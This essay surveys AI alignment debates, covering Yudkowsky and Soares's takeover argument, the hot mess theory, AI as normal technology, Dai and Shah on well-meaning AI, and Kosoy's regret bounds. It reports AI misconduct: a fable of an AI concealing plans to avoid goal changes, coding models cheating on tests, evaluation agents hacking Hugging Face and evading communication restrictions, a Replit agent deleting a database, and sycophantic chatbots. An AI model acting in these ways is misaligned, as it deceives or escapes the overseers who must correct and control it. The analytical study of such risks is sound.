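Some of Barnett's evidence comes from a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, but Barnett didn't expect the next generation of AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. Barnett also found that Yudkowsky had praised the remark in 2010 that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Anyone who believed that would expect an AI able to discuss human values to arrive too late to help with safety. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky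 did not expect models to become so good at language so early.

Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. He wrote that success with the predictions helps the way smooth ball bearings would help someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine. In his 2024 comment, he added that if anyone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would say about the burning building, he would have said it obviously could.

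Bensinger supported this with a fable from a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it makes people happy. As it becomes more intelligent, it asks whether it may inject people with heroin. The programmers forbid drugs, so it starts planning to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates. It realises that the programmers would change its goal if they knew, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring. The AI speaks good English and knows exactly what its makers would object to, so the fable can't be a warning about poor understanding.

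Bensinger also asked what Barnett's ranking function was for, since an AI could already consult a human. Barnett answered that having the function in a computer is considerably more valuable. This is true in practice, because a developer can consult a program millions of times during training. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares responses with written principles, and developers use its judgements for further training. A commenter replying to Yudkowsky saw a larger change, which was that AIs came to understand people's wishes before they became dangerous. An AI has to understand those wishes before it can care about them, and the old fear was that any AI able to understand them would already be dangerous. Developers can now make that understanding a target of training, though the commenter added that deception could also meet that target.

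Soares thought Barnett was focusing on the wrong ability, since nobody doubted that an AI could work out what to do if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. The hard part, he said, is to single out something that stays good when a very powerful system pursues it as far as it can. Suppose an AI isn't sure whether its goal is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to. It could find out by constructing an outcome that looks good to people but isn't. If people give that outcome a thumbs-up, the AI learns that its goal is the thumbs-up.

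Barnett answered that GPT-4 could already do nearly as well at this as ordinary people can. Soares granted that careful enough humans could choose a good target indirectly, by pointing to whatever people would endorse after enough thought. But he expected much worse results from pointing to what a model's imperfect imitation of a person would endorse, because small flaws in how it reflects would grow into large differences in its conclusions. He also considered choosing a good target less than a fifth of the problem, and thought most of the difficulty lay in pointing an AI at any chosen target at all.

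The two sides also disagreed about the essay that gave the slogan its name. On Barnett's reading, Bensinger's genie obediently maximises exactly the function its makers wrote, but doesn't care what they *intended* by it. Bensinger agreed with this reading. At the time he would also have said that a young AI won't share people's values by default even if it understands them, but he conceded that the essay doesn't say this explicitly. He now thinks parts of the essay are wrong or confusing, including its apparent assumption that someone could write out an advanced AI's goal by hand.

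An AI can understand what we want and not act on it for two reasons. Its developers may have specified the wrong goal, or they may have had the right goal in mind but failed to train the AI to pursue it. Barnett's evidence counts mainly against the first worry. If a model interprets a request as the user meant it, developers no longer have to spell out every exception in advance. The second worry depends on what training produces, and a model's sensible answers about ethics are much weaker evidence about that.

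A year later, Barnett restated his case, writing that models usually carry out instructions as people intend and don't merely understand them. This is stronger evidence than good answers to ethical questions, because it bears on both whether a model understands what people want and whether it acts on that understanding. A language model also acts by producing text, so predicting what a helpful person would write can amount to helping. One participant in the dispute thought that children learn morality in a similar way, by predicting how others will react and letting the predictions guide them.

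But "usually" leaves out some important cases, such as the coding models in the study by Zhong and colleagues that cheated despite clear instructions to leave the tests alone. In a smaller example, the writer Gwern Branwen complained in late 2023 that ChatGPT nearly always rhymed when asked for a poem that didn't rhyme. It could explain what rhyme was, and an older, much weaker model handled the same request easily. Branwen suspected that the way models split words into pieces hides how the words sound, so ChatGPT fell back on the rhyming verse that had earned it good ratings. If so, even this failure was partly due to limited ability. Experiments that directly examine what knowledge models have when they fail can give better evidence than such anecdotes.

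Yudkowsky could also reply that the trouble he predicted begins at a much higher level of ability. That would reconcile his view with the evidence so far, but it would leave unclear what would count against it. One commenter therefore asked him to name the level. The commenter also asked whether a model would contradict his theory if it did long tasks on a computer about as well as someone in the top 1% of people, followed instructions as intended, and let its operators shut it down or modify it.

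### The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rest anything on a badly written goal. They argue that nobody writes an AI's goals at all. Carlsmith reconstructs their argument in four steps:

1. Current techniques will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives.
2. What an AI with such drives most wants is a world that is basically worthless to humans.
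3. A superintelligent AI would be able to take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if people build superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, it will take over and create such a world.

This is a much stronger claim than the 2013 argument, which is only that an AI *can* know what we want and not care. The first two steps turn that possibility into a prediction.

In the book's online supplement, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...* (2025) answers the objection that language models learn from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such training makes an AI likelier to care about human concepts, "but this doesn't help much". They compare an AI's drives to the output of a million monkeys at typewriters. The monkeys are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, than the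 whole of Shakespeare, but they still won't produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ideas such as kindness may get mixed into an AI's drives, but argue that caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. They point out that chatbots already seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic.

The comparison with monkeys typing at random assumes that success is unlikely, which is what it needs to show. Unlike random typing, training repeatedly corrects a model towards behaviour that people prefer. The chance of success might be tiny or quite large, and estimating it requires evidence about training.

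Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote his review, thinks the evidence is better than the book allows. He agrees that an AI can understand helpfulness without being motivated by it. But researchers who look inside models often find recognisable concepts, although he warns that these are also the easiest to notice. Simple training methods have produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to new situations. When models deceive people or resist being shut down, they mostly seem to be pursuing something familiar, such as finishing a task. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal, though he said this could change fast.

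He also complains, reasonably, that pessimists treat a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that good behaviour from an AI that can't take over is weak evidence about one that can. But then the bad behaviour of today's chatbots should also be weaker evidence than the supplement suggests.

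Carlsmith's other criticism, of the second step, rests on his view that developers need not build an AI whose long-term goals have to be exactly right. Yudkowsky calls such an AI, which people would trust to shape the future without further correction, a "sovereign". Developers can instead aim for a "corrigible" AI, whose goals may be flawed but which follows instructions and doesn't go rogue. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is the better target for now, but they expect the attempt to fail.

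Carlsmith concedes two of their reasons for doubt. Strange motives would make it harder to predict an AI's behavior in untested situations. And an AI with even some long-term goals may look for the nearest plan that its scruples don't rule out, like the machine in the fable that gave up heroin and turned to the brain's own opiates.

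## The view that capability is the main difficulty

Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI that understands people well and pursues its own aims with great skill. Other researchers think a lack of ability is the greater difficulty, but they mean different things by this. Some think most failures are ordinary unreliability, in which an AI system lacks context, loses track of a long task or shows poor judgement. These failures can be explained without supposing that the system was aiming at anything else. Wei Dai claims that an AI could sincerely try to help and still do enormous harm because it lacked particular abilities, such as good philosophical judgement. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other, since unreliability may be common without doing much harm, and the harm Dai describes may be permanent even if it is rare.

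### The "hot mess" argument

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a research scientist at Google Brain, questioned the assumption behind many fears about superintelligence that a very intelligent AI will also be "supercoherent", meaning that it will pursue one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. Humans are apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they want incompatible things, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. When the language models of the time behaved unexpectedly, they hardly ever seemed to have a clear goal of their own. Their actions were badly thought out, and a slightly different prompt might have changed them. Sohl-Dickstein therefore proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

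Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by collecting the judgements of 14 people he knew. All of them had a doctorate or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them chose the 60 entities to be judged, which were machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. The coherence question asked, among other things, how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his theory, and nobody ranked both qualities, so their views on how the two are related could not shape the result. In the averaged rankings, the more intelligent entities were judged less coherent within each group: living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. The raters also judged machine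 learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

This is weak evidence about future AI, and Sohl-Dickstein called the experiment a pilot. It records the opinions of a small group with similar backgrounds. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the question in different ways. They may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. As Sohl-Dickstein points out, crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand less of crows' behavior. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, liked the survey but found the arguments too weak to support the conclusion. In 2026 researchers tested the idea more directly by measuring incoherence in models' errors.

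Even if the theory is true, an incoherent agent can be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein himself describes people as a hot mess, and they have driven many other species to extinction without making it their goal. He also acknowledged that an agent could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. Its effectiveness is roughly its raw ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If raw ability grows tenfold while the fraction falls from 50% to 20%, the agent becomes four times as effective. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the forum version of the essay, suggested that people should worry less about coherence and ask how much influence a system has on its environment.

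Sohl-Dickstein thought incoherent AI would still pose risks, which he compared to those of industrial accidents and misinformation. An AI that single-mindedly pursued the wrong goal could threaten humanity's existence, but he thought accidents were more likely. Incoherence is also less likely to surprise people, because it shows at every stage of development, while a supercoherent AI with slightly wrong goals might seem cooperative until it turned on them.

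### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also doubt that misaligned superintelligence deserves so much attention, but for different reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they propose treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing. But they think people can stop a capable system from becoming a powerful one, because organisations decide what it has access to and usually require it to succeed at less important work first.

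Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted a system like it with important decisions. For this reason, they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative, because more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty.

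Narayanan and Kapoor also stress how much context models lack. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is marketing a product or trying to steal passwords. Better motives would not supply that information, and giving the model access to the sender's private data would create new security risks. The two therefore want the main defences to be outside the model, including email filters, strict limits on what each system can reach, automatic shut-offs and designs that let people reverse what an AI has done. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that people can control AI without aligning it and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

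Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped to measure ordinary unreliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, such as browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. The paper measured consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36.

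The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. They performed well when a tool broke, but many of them did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. The newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better, but on the general tasks it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

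These results support the view that ordinary unreliability is widespread and persistent, at least on two sets of tasks. But they don't show that the agents' motives are good. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user never intended. Their examples of unreliability include a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, which may have been either a mistake or a failure of motivation.

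In July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) still held that the framework was correct, unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, makes the future unlike the past. Two months later, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) addressed a harder case. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI agents had got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Other agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. Many people in AI safety saw a crisis for alignment, while Kapoor and Narayanan presented their view as a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities.

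The incident poses problems for both sides. The agents were clearly capable, and they pursued something nobody had asked them to get, so ordinary unreliability is a poor explanation. On the other hand, they could do this only because the barriers around them failed, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building better barriers. But if control without alignment isn't particularly hard, it is surprising that a leading AI company didn't manage it in its own evaluation.

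### Common failures and dangerous ones

People who stress motivation can accept that most failures are ordinary unreliability. Their best reply is that the common failures are also the ones people are most likely to notice and fix. A customer complains when an assistant refunds the wrong amount, and the company that sold the assistant loses money until it fixes the problem. Early tests similarly catch the robot that steals paperclips, but an AI that has the wrong aims and knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the tests are over. Carlsmith's worry that good behaviour in safe tests may not carry over to dangerous situations applies even to an AI that isn't deceiving anyone. Making an AI with the wrong aims more reliable would make it better at pursuing them.

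Narayanan and Kapoor respond in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that deception is "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Advances in AI also make deception easier to detect, and defenders can examine a model's internal workings and put several layers of protection around it. They acknowledge that the value of examining a model depends on how it is designed and how much developers invest in the tools for examining it. A further difficulty arises if AI systems do much of the checking, because people then have to trust those systems' motives too.

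The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely discussed scenario *AI 2027*, also objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "speculative". Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticises them for labelling a risk speculative and then giving speculative risks a low priority. The objection seems fair if they use the label in place of an argument. An asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting the Earth was a speculative risk in their sense, but astronomers had good reason to keep measuring it. Narayanan and Kapoor do support research on misalignment and favour general resilience to unexpected harms, so the dispute is mostly about how much to prepare before the research is finished.

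### How a well-meaning AI could do great harm

In the comments on Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment, Dai argued that things could still go very badly even if developers solved the motivation problem, so that every AI tried to do what its operator wanted. Machine learning systems often fail on doctored or unfamiliar inputs, and Dai saw no reason to think that human values are more robust.

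An AI might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. It might offer them things they can't resist, such as far more addictive versions of video games and social media. If someone asked it for moral guidance, it might sincerely offer an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Even an AI looking for ways to make the world better might do damage, because it would search through many possibilities, and the one people liked best might exploit a weakness in their judgement.

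Some of this would happen without AI, as Dai accepted. But AI may speed up technology much more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it. People also need protection from each other's AIs. If Alice would gain by manipulating Bob, an AI that is perfectly aligned with Alice will help her do it, so Bob's own AI has to be competent enough to notice and stop it.

Shah answered that a well-motivated AI could defer to people. He wrote that it should be easy to get such an AI to realise that it ought to help people understand their values and avoid drastic, irreversible steps until they do. He was less optimistic about defending people against manipulation, since an AI can't take its time to become competent while someone is already manipulating its user.

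Dai agreed that an AI would easily realise it should help, but thought actually helping would be much harder. Even to follow a rule against irreversible steps, an AI needs some idea of what matters, because nearly everything it does is irreversible in some respect. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering might consider humanity's spread into space a catastrophe. By that person's standards, spending money on anything except preventing it could be a drastic and irreversible mistake.

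Shah replied that he had meant only that the AI should be able to predict which actions a person would find crazy, and get approval before taking them. Most employees know which decisions need their manager's approval. Another participant added that caution may not require much knowledge of human values. In this participant's unpublished experiments, an AI that avoided large changes in its ability to achieve even randomly chosen goals had behaved sensibly.

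Dai answered that asking is itself risky because the manager is fragile. Dai compared a human to a badly designed AI that is full of security holes, confused about its own goals, and considered safe only because it has passed tests on a narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful AI could not safely ask a person just any question. It would have to break a big decision into smaller questions that the person could handle, then work out from the answers what the person would have said about the whole. Even an AI with the best of intentions may not know how to ask. Suppose A has invented a game that H might never want to stop playing, and wants to know whether H would approve of it. If A describes the game too vividly, the description itself may hook H, but if A leaves out too much, H's answer will be useless.

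Shah suggested giving AI systems responsibility gradually. People would have time to work out what they want and could insist on long deliberation before approving anything with a large impact. This is a good answer if the danger comes from haste, but extra time won't help much if thinking about the question corrupts the person who has to answer it. Dai also pointed out that cautious operators might lose out to reckless ones, and Shah agreed that competition would make the problem harder.

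By this point Shah and Dai were partly talking about different problems. Shah said that he had been discussing how to get AI systems to do what people want, and Dai how to make the future go well. Shah expected solutions to Dai's problems to come mostly from people coordinating, such as by agreeing on norms for using AI. Dai asked why people couldn't also coordinate to delay AI until someone had solved the motivation problem, which would make that problem less urgent too. Shah answered that AI development was already under way, whereas norms about future uses would be easier to agree on, because people find it easier to bind their future selves and are wary of new things. Dai then asked whether the same reasoning would once have predicted, wrongly, that humanity would agree not to develop AI.

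### How much each problem matters

Christiano agreed that Dai's problem was real. He had conceded that his narrow definition of alignment should not determine which problem takes priority, so he needed a separate reason to prioritize motivation. He called that reason "entirely quantitative and very empirically contingent". He thought there was more than a one in three chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 "subjective years", a term that presumably allows for faster change than the calendar shows. He guessed that alignment failures would destroy about 20% of the future's value in those cases. That gives an expected loss of about 6.7%, or about 0.3% a year over 20 years. Christiano thought that work on how society's values change might be ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment.

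Dai thought well-meaning AI was about as likely to ruin the future by corrupting human values as badly motivated AI was to ruin it in other ways. Dai put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within the same period. These were all guesses, and their value depends largely on the reasons behind them.

Christiano gave two main reasons for his lower estimate. First, solving alignment would make it easier to protect people's values, because aligned AI systems could handle economic and political competition for their owners while the owners reflected at their own pace and took control of their resources later. Second, most people care little about how their values change, so understanding the subject better might not make much difference. Dai drew nearly the opposite conclusion from this indifference. If people care only a little, it becomes more important that protection take little effort,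 and it should be easier to persuade a few AI designers to provide it than to persuade every user to want it.

Dai and Christiano agreed more about how to divide researchers than their estimates suggest. Dai guessed that about 20 researchers were working mainly on AI motivation and none on the corruption of values by well-meaning AI. Even someone who thought the risk of corruption was a tenth as large should probably want at least two people to study it. Christiano said that a ratio of about ten researchers on motivation to one on corruption seemed right.

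Chatbots have since provided an ambiguous example of the kind of harm Dai described. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the harmful effects of flattering chatbots, including so-called "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. If a chatbot flatters people because its training rewarded it for winning their approval, it may have the wrong aim. But a chatbot could also be trying to comfort a distressed user and be unable to tell that it was feeding a delusion. It would then be doing harm because it lacked judgement, even though it meant well, and better motives would not be enough to fix the problem.

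### What to work on

Dai and those who worry about unreliability would both want more work even if developers learned to build AI that always tries to help, but they would recommend different work. If unreliability is the main problem, developers should test agents repeatedly under varied conditions, limit what the agents can access and find out why they lose track of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum standards of consistency and safety before they use an agent for real work. They also think an agent that acts alone should meet a higher standard than one whose work a person reviews. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to a programmer who checks its code, but unacceptable if it issues refunds by itself.

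Dai wanted AI that is at least as good at philosophical questions as at technical ones. People could then ask it whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether a moving moral argument was sound or manipulative. Dai also wanted researchers to find out how hard such problems are. Evidence that they are too hard might persuade governments to slow AI development.

The two approaches treat human oversight very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people to monitor AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, experiments where subjects lose little, such as a £20 bonus they give to charity, provide little evidence about this. If their prediction is wrong, an AI may be able to talk the people monitoring it out of stepping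 in, so Dai's worries about manipulation apply to them too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Market pressure works best when customers can recognise the errors. A customer will complain if a travel assistant cancels the wrong flight, but may be happy with an AI that has gradually distorted their values.

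## The view that alignment must first be formally defined

Kosoy, who leads research at CORAL and is a doctoral student at the Technion, doubts that someone with enough information could say whether motivation or capability had failed, though people who stress either one assume so. In a review of Christiano's definition, she argued that intent alignment is too ill-defined to be much use, and that where it does have a definite meaning, it is too weak a condition to deal with the urgent core of the problem. She would rather begin with a mathematical criterion of success and then look for designs that provably meet it, which is a version of the definition-optimization split that Shah had rejected.

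### When a mistake becomes a different goal

Kosoy's challenge concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what a person wants from their behaviour. To do this, the AI must assume something about how behaviour relates to wants. Suppose it assumes that people mostly do what they enjoy. It sees H spend two hours a day in traffic, infers that H loves traffic and starts arranging longer journeys. Is it trying to do what H wants but mistaken about what that is, or is it pursuing something else?

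On Christiano's de dicto reading, the AI seems to be aligned. Its aim is "whatever H wants", and it has made a bad estimate, as A did with the apples. But someone could just as well describe it as an AI that maximises time spent in traffic. Both descriptions fit the program and predict the same journeys. Kosoy concludes that intent alignment depends on both the algorithm and how an observer interprets it.

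Shah answered that the AI she described was probably not intent-aligned, though he acknowledged some fuzziness and said it depended on the details. He found it clearer that the AI was not corrigible. He accepted that the verdict requires interpretation, but thought an interpretation can still be good evidence about whether a system is safe. He expected that in most cases the answer would be fairly clear to anyone who had all the facts.

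Willingness to accept correction gives a usable test here. If H complains and the AI drops its theory about traffic, it was probably mistaken about H. If it treats the complaint as another thing H does, and therefore presumably enjoys, talking to it won't help. But errors vary in size. Someone asked Christiano about an AI whose hand-written method for inferring wishes works well, except that it never learns that its user objects to "mindcrime", meaning harm to simulated minds. That AI has missed one value, while the traffic AI has missed nearly all of them. Christiano's definition doesn't specify where between the two an AI stops being aligned.

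Another critic of intent alignment found a similar problem with the word "operator". If a programmer hijacks the channel through which H sends instructions, an AI that keeps obeying the channel will follow the programmer's instructions instead of H's. To notice the change, the AI needs a detailed understanding of the people sending the instructions. Whether it serves the right person therefore depends partly on how well it understands the world, which is a matter of competence.

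### A well-meaning AI with a false picture of the world

Shah argued that an AI with good motives would mostly make small mistakes. Kosoy replied that a well-intentioned mistake could also be a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for the user. An AI's abilities can be uneven, and if it plans brilliantly but judges evidence badly, its skill at planning will make the damage worse.

In her example, Alpha is an AI that wants to help its user, and Beta is a hostile superintelligence that might exist elsewhere and have enough computing power to simulate the Earth.

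1. Alpha considers many explanations of what it observes. One of them is that it lives in a simulation that Beta controls.
2. Beta's simulation would match the real Earth exactly until some chosen moment, so nothing Alpha has seen counts against this explanation.
3. After that moment the simulation would depart from reality, in a way that makes some irreversible action look best for the user.
4. If Alpha gives the simulation enough weight, it takes the action. But it is on the real Earth, where the action is a disaster for the user and serves Beta's purposes.

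More observation can't protect Alpha. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the simulation (S) against the ordinary Earth (E) after seeing some data are

P(S | data) / P(E | data) = [P(S) / P(E)] × [P(data | S) / P(data | E)].

Both hypotheses predict the same data up to the chosen moment, so the last factor is 1. Until then, Alpha's relative confidence in them depends only on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. If it starts out thinking the simulation is twice as likely, it will still think so after years of watching.

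Shah thought this was possible in theory but would be quite surprising, especially in an AI that developers had trained to accept correction. If Alpha can predict that its user would veto the irreversible action and goes ahead anyway, it isn't corrigible and would be hard to call intent-aligned. Kosoy answered that adding corrigibility as a second condition means conceding that good intentions are not enough. Alpha may also be unable to predict the veto, because the user would approve in the world Alpha believes it inhabits. Even the real user might approve if Alpha manipulated them, since a false belief about the simulation could also disable Alpha's safeguards against manipulating people.

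Shah accepted that a flawed way of forming beliefs could systematically lead to catastrophe, but he had seen no argument that this failure was likely. The first very capable AI systems might never think about simulations, or nobody might be able to construct such a convincing false hypothesis. He thought it more likely that an AI would optimise for something people don't want. Kosoy replied that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is large enough and may take a long time to solve. She added that people had already worked on this one for a while without finding an easy solution.

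As a possible solution, Kosoy suggests in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of short notes, that designers might in principle give an AI an "atheist prior", which would exclude simulation hypotheses from the start. She thinks this might be very difficult in practice. It would require some knowledge of potential simulators, and she warns that having this knowledge might expose people to blackmail.

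The example resembles ordinary fraud, though most readers will find it far-fetched. A loyal bookkeeper may transfer the firm's savings to a stranger after receiving forged letters that fit everything the bookkeeper knows about the firm. Nobody would blame the bookkeeper's motives for the loss, and a more loyal bookkeeper would not have prevented it.

### The imitation and the oracle

Wei Dai doubts whether the two halves of Shah's split can be solved separately. Suppose someone builds a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H. This solves the motivation problem, but the imitation is no more capable than a human, and there is no obvious way to transfer its motives to a more powerful system. Dai thinks a definition would be easier to reuse, because once researchers had a utility function that captured what H wants, they could give it to one powerful optimiser after another.

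To make the imitation more capable, Dai lets it consult an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. Some questions would cause the oracle to start optimising for something harmful. The imitation isn't very careful, and in most versions of the story it asks one of these questions and destroys the world. Dai asks whether this is a failure of motivation or of competence.

Shah first called it a clear failure of competence, because the imitation didn't want to destroy the world and didn't foresee that it would. Dai replied that it also looks like a failure of motivation, because once the oracle has begun its harmful work, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what H wants. Dai added that if safety researchers had worked out in advance which questions were safe, it would be odd to say they had contributed nothing to solving the motivation problem.

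Shah then explained that he meant the imitation alone. He said the pair has no single motivation, so the split does not apply to it. This surprised Dai, because Christiano's research aimed at a similar system, in which a human answers questions with help from many copies of that human. If the split does not apply to systems with several agents, it might not apply to Christiano's either.

Christiano thought that it did apply, because "trying" makes as much sense for a group of agents as for one. In his view, the oracle is not aligned when it receives a question that sets off harmful optimisation, and the pair is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such a question. Dai pointed out that alignment is then a property of a system in a particular situation. He suggested that the system itself might be called aligned if people can expect to keep it out of the bad situations for a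 reasonable time, but that condition also depends on the competence of the people keeping it out.

After reading this exchange, Shah mostly agreed with Christiano. He said that the pair is incoherent, so one can say that it is not intent-aligned without being able to say what it is trying to do. He thought Christiano's system of copies might be one of the few coherent ones. Dai gave a counterexample to that too, in which the human at the top asks for a good approximation of H's utility function and then asks which action would maximise it. Every copy would mean well, but together they would build the sort of maximiser that Shah hoped to avoid.

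Dai's example seriously weakens the case for a clean split between motivation and competence, and Shah admitted that nobody can yet define a motive formally enough for others to work on competence without knowing the details. Shah's preferred split is vague, but it may apply to more systems than the definition-optimization split. The definition-optimization split plainly doesn't apply to a system like the imitation and its oracle, which Dai counted in its favour. Christiano replied that it also doesn't apply to the AI systems people are likely to build by default. Researchers who adopt it gain clarity by limiting which designs they can discuss.

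### A protocol, some assumptions and a bound

In Kosoy's programme, researchers design a learning protocol, a set of rules for how the AI observes, asks questions and acts. They write down assumptions about the world, including the user, in mathematical form. Then they prove that under those assumptions the protocol does almost as well as some ideal. This result is called a regret bound.

Regret is a standard measure in learning theory. Over *T* rounds it is

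Regret(*T*) = E[*U*\*(*T*)] − E[*U*(*T*)],

where *U*\*(*T*) is the total score of an ideal policy, *U*(*T*) is the learner's total score, and E means the average over chance events. A regret bound is a proof that Regret(*T*) stays below some limit *B*(*T*) in every world that the assumptions allow. If *B*(*T*)/*T* shrinks towards zero, the learner eventually does about as well per round as the ideal.

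Suppose A buys H one piece of fruit a day for 100 days. The shop sells four kinds. H would love one of them but has never tried any, so neither A nor H knows which. The right fruit is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. A policy that knows the right fruit from the start earns 100. If A tries each kind in turn, it makes at most three mistakes before finding the right one, so its regret is at most 3, or 0.03 a day, whichever fruit H loves.

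Now suppose that one of the three wrong fruits makes H so ill that H never eats fruit again. Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake like this a trap. If A tries the fruits in random order, it has an even chance of reaching the bad fruit before the right one, in which case it earns nothing. Its regret is about 50, and no other order would reduce it.

Subjective regret compares A with an ideal agent that has the user's knowledge instead of complete knowledge. Suppose A spends the first day asking H about allergies and buys nothing. H may or may not know which fruit is dangerous.

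| Average score over 100 days | H knows which fruit is dangerous | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent that knows everything | 100 | 100 |
| Ideal agent with H's knowledge | 99 | 49.7 |
| A, asking first | 98 | 49.2 |
| A's ordinary regret | 2 | 50.8 |
| A's subjective regret | 1 | 0.5 |

Asking first keeps A's subjective regret at 1 or less in both cases. If H knew about the dangerous fruit and A started buying without asking, A's subjective regret would be about 49. A good subjective regret bound therefore requires A to find out what H knows before taking risks, but not to avoid a danger that nobody knows about. In the last column, A has almost no subjective regret, but H still has about an even chance of giving up fruit for good.

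The example also assumes that A can see whether H liked the fruit, but real assistants often can't see whether a user liked what they did. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers a learner that never perceives its reward but can estimate it at any moment by running an experiment, such as asking, though the experiment may have downsides. It derives a regret bound for this case too.

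A subjective regret bound covers motivation and competence together. The AI that thinks H loves traffic has high regret whether its intentions are good or bad, so a designer who can prove that regret is low does not need to know what the AI was trying to do. Shah conceded that subjective regret bounds were significantly better than what he had in mind when he criticised the definition-optimization split.

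At the time, Kosoy proposed a protocol called dialogic reinforcement learning. The AI asks the user questions, with explanations in ordinary language, and a debate helps to check those explanations. Other rules deal with users who don't answer, contradict themselves or change their minds. The AI also limits how hard it optimises its choice of question, because the most effective question might manipulate the user. It needs a certain level of confidence before it does anything risky.

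Kosoy listed 14 such features and asked which of them an AI needs for intent alignment, since she couldn't tell. Shah replied that an intent-aligned AI should do several of them anyway, such as coping with contradictory answers, and that others were only ways of implementing a feature like not manipulating the user. He wasn't sure what a few of them were about. Kosoy said she didn't understand this answer and suggested ending the discussion there. Her question was probably the most practical test of her claim that intent alignment is too vague to guide a design, and Shah's answer didn't refute that claim. He thought designers should aim at good motives and expect most of these features to follow, but this gives limited help to someone who has to write the protocol.

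### How much the assumptions have to carry

Kosoy would protect against Beta with a prior that guarantees some actions are safe in the short term, such as leaving the world alone and asking only questions that the AI has not optimised too hard. Beta's attack requires a hypothesis under which Alpha has to act without consulting its user. Kosoy's prior excludes every such hypothesis, so Alpha always has time to ask.

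Shah objected that the argument depended entirely on the assumption about the prior. Kosoy had just made the same complaint about intent alignment. She imagined a designer who gives an AI a symbol defined as whatever the user truly wants, and tells the AI to maximise it. This AI is intent-aligned, and anything terrible it does is an innocent mistake. But unless the designer adds specific assumptions about what the symbol refers to, the AI could do anything. Shah agreed, and asked why the complaint didn't also apply to regret bounds.

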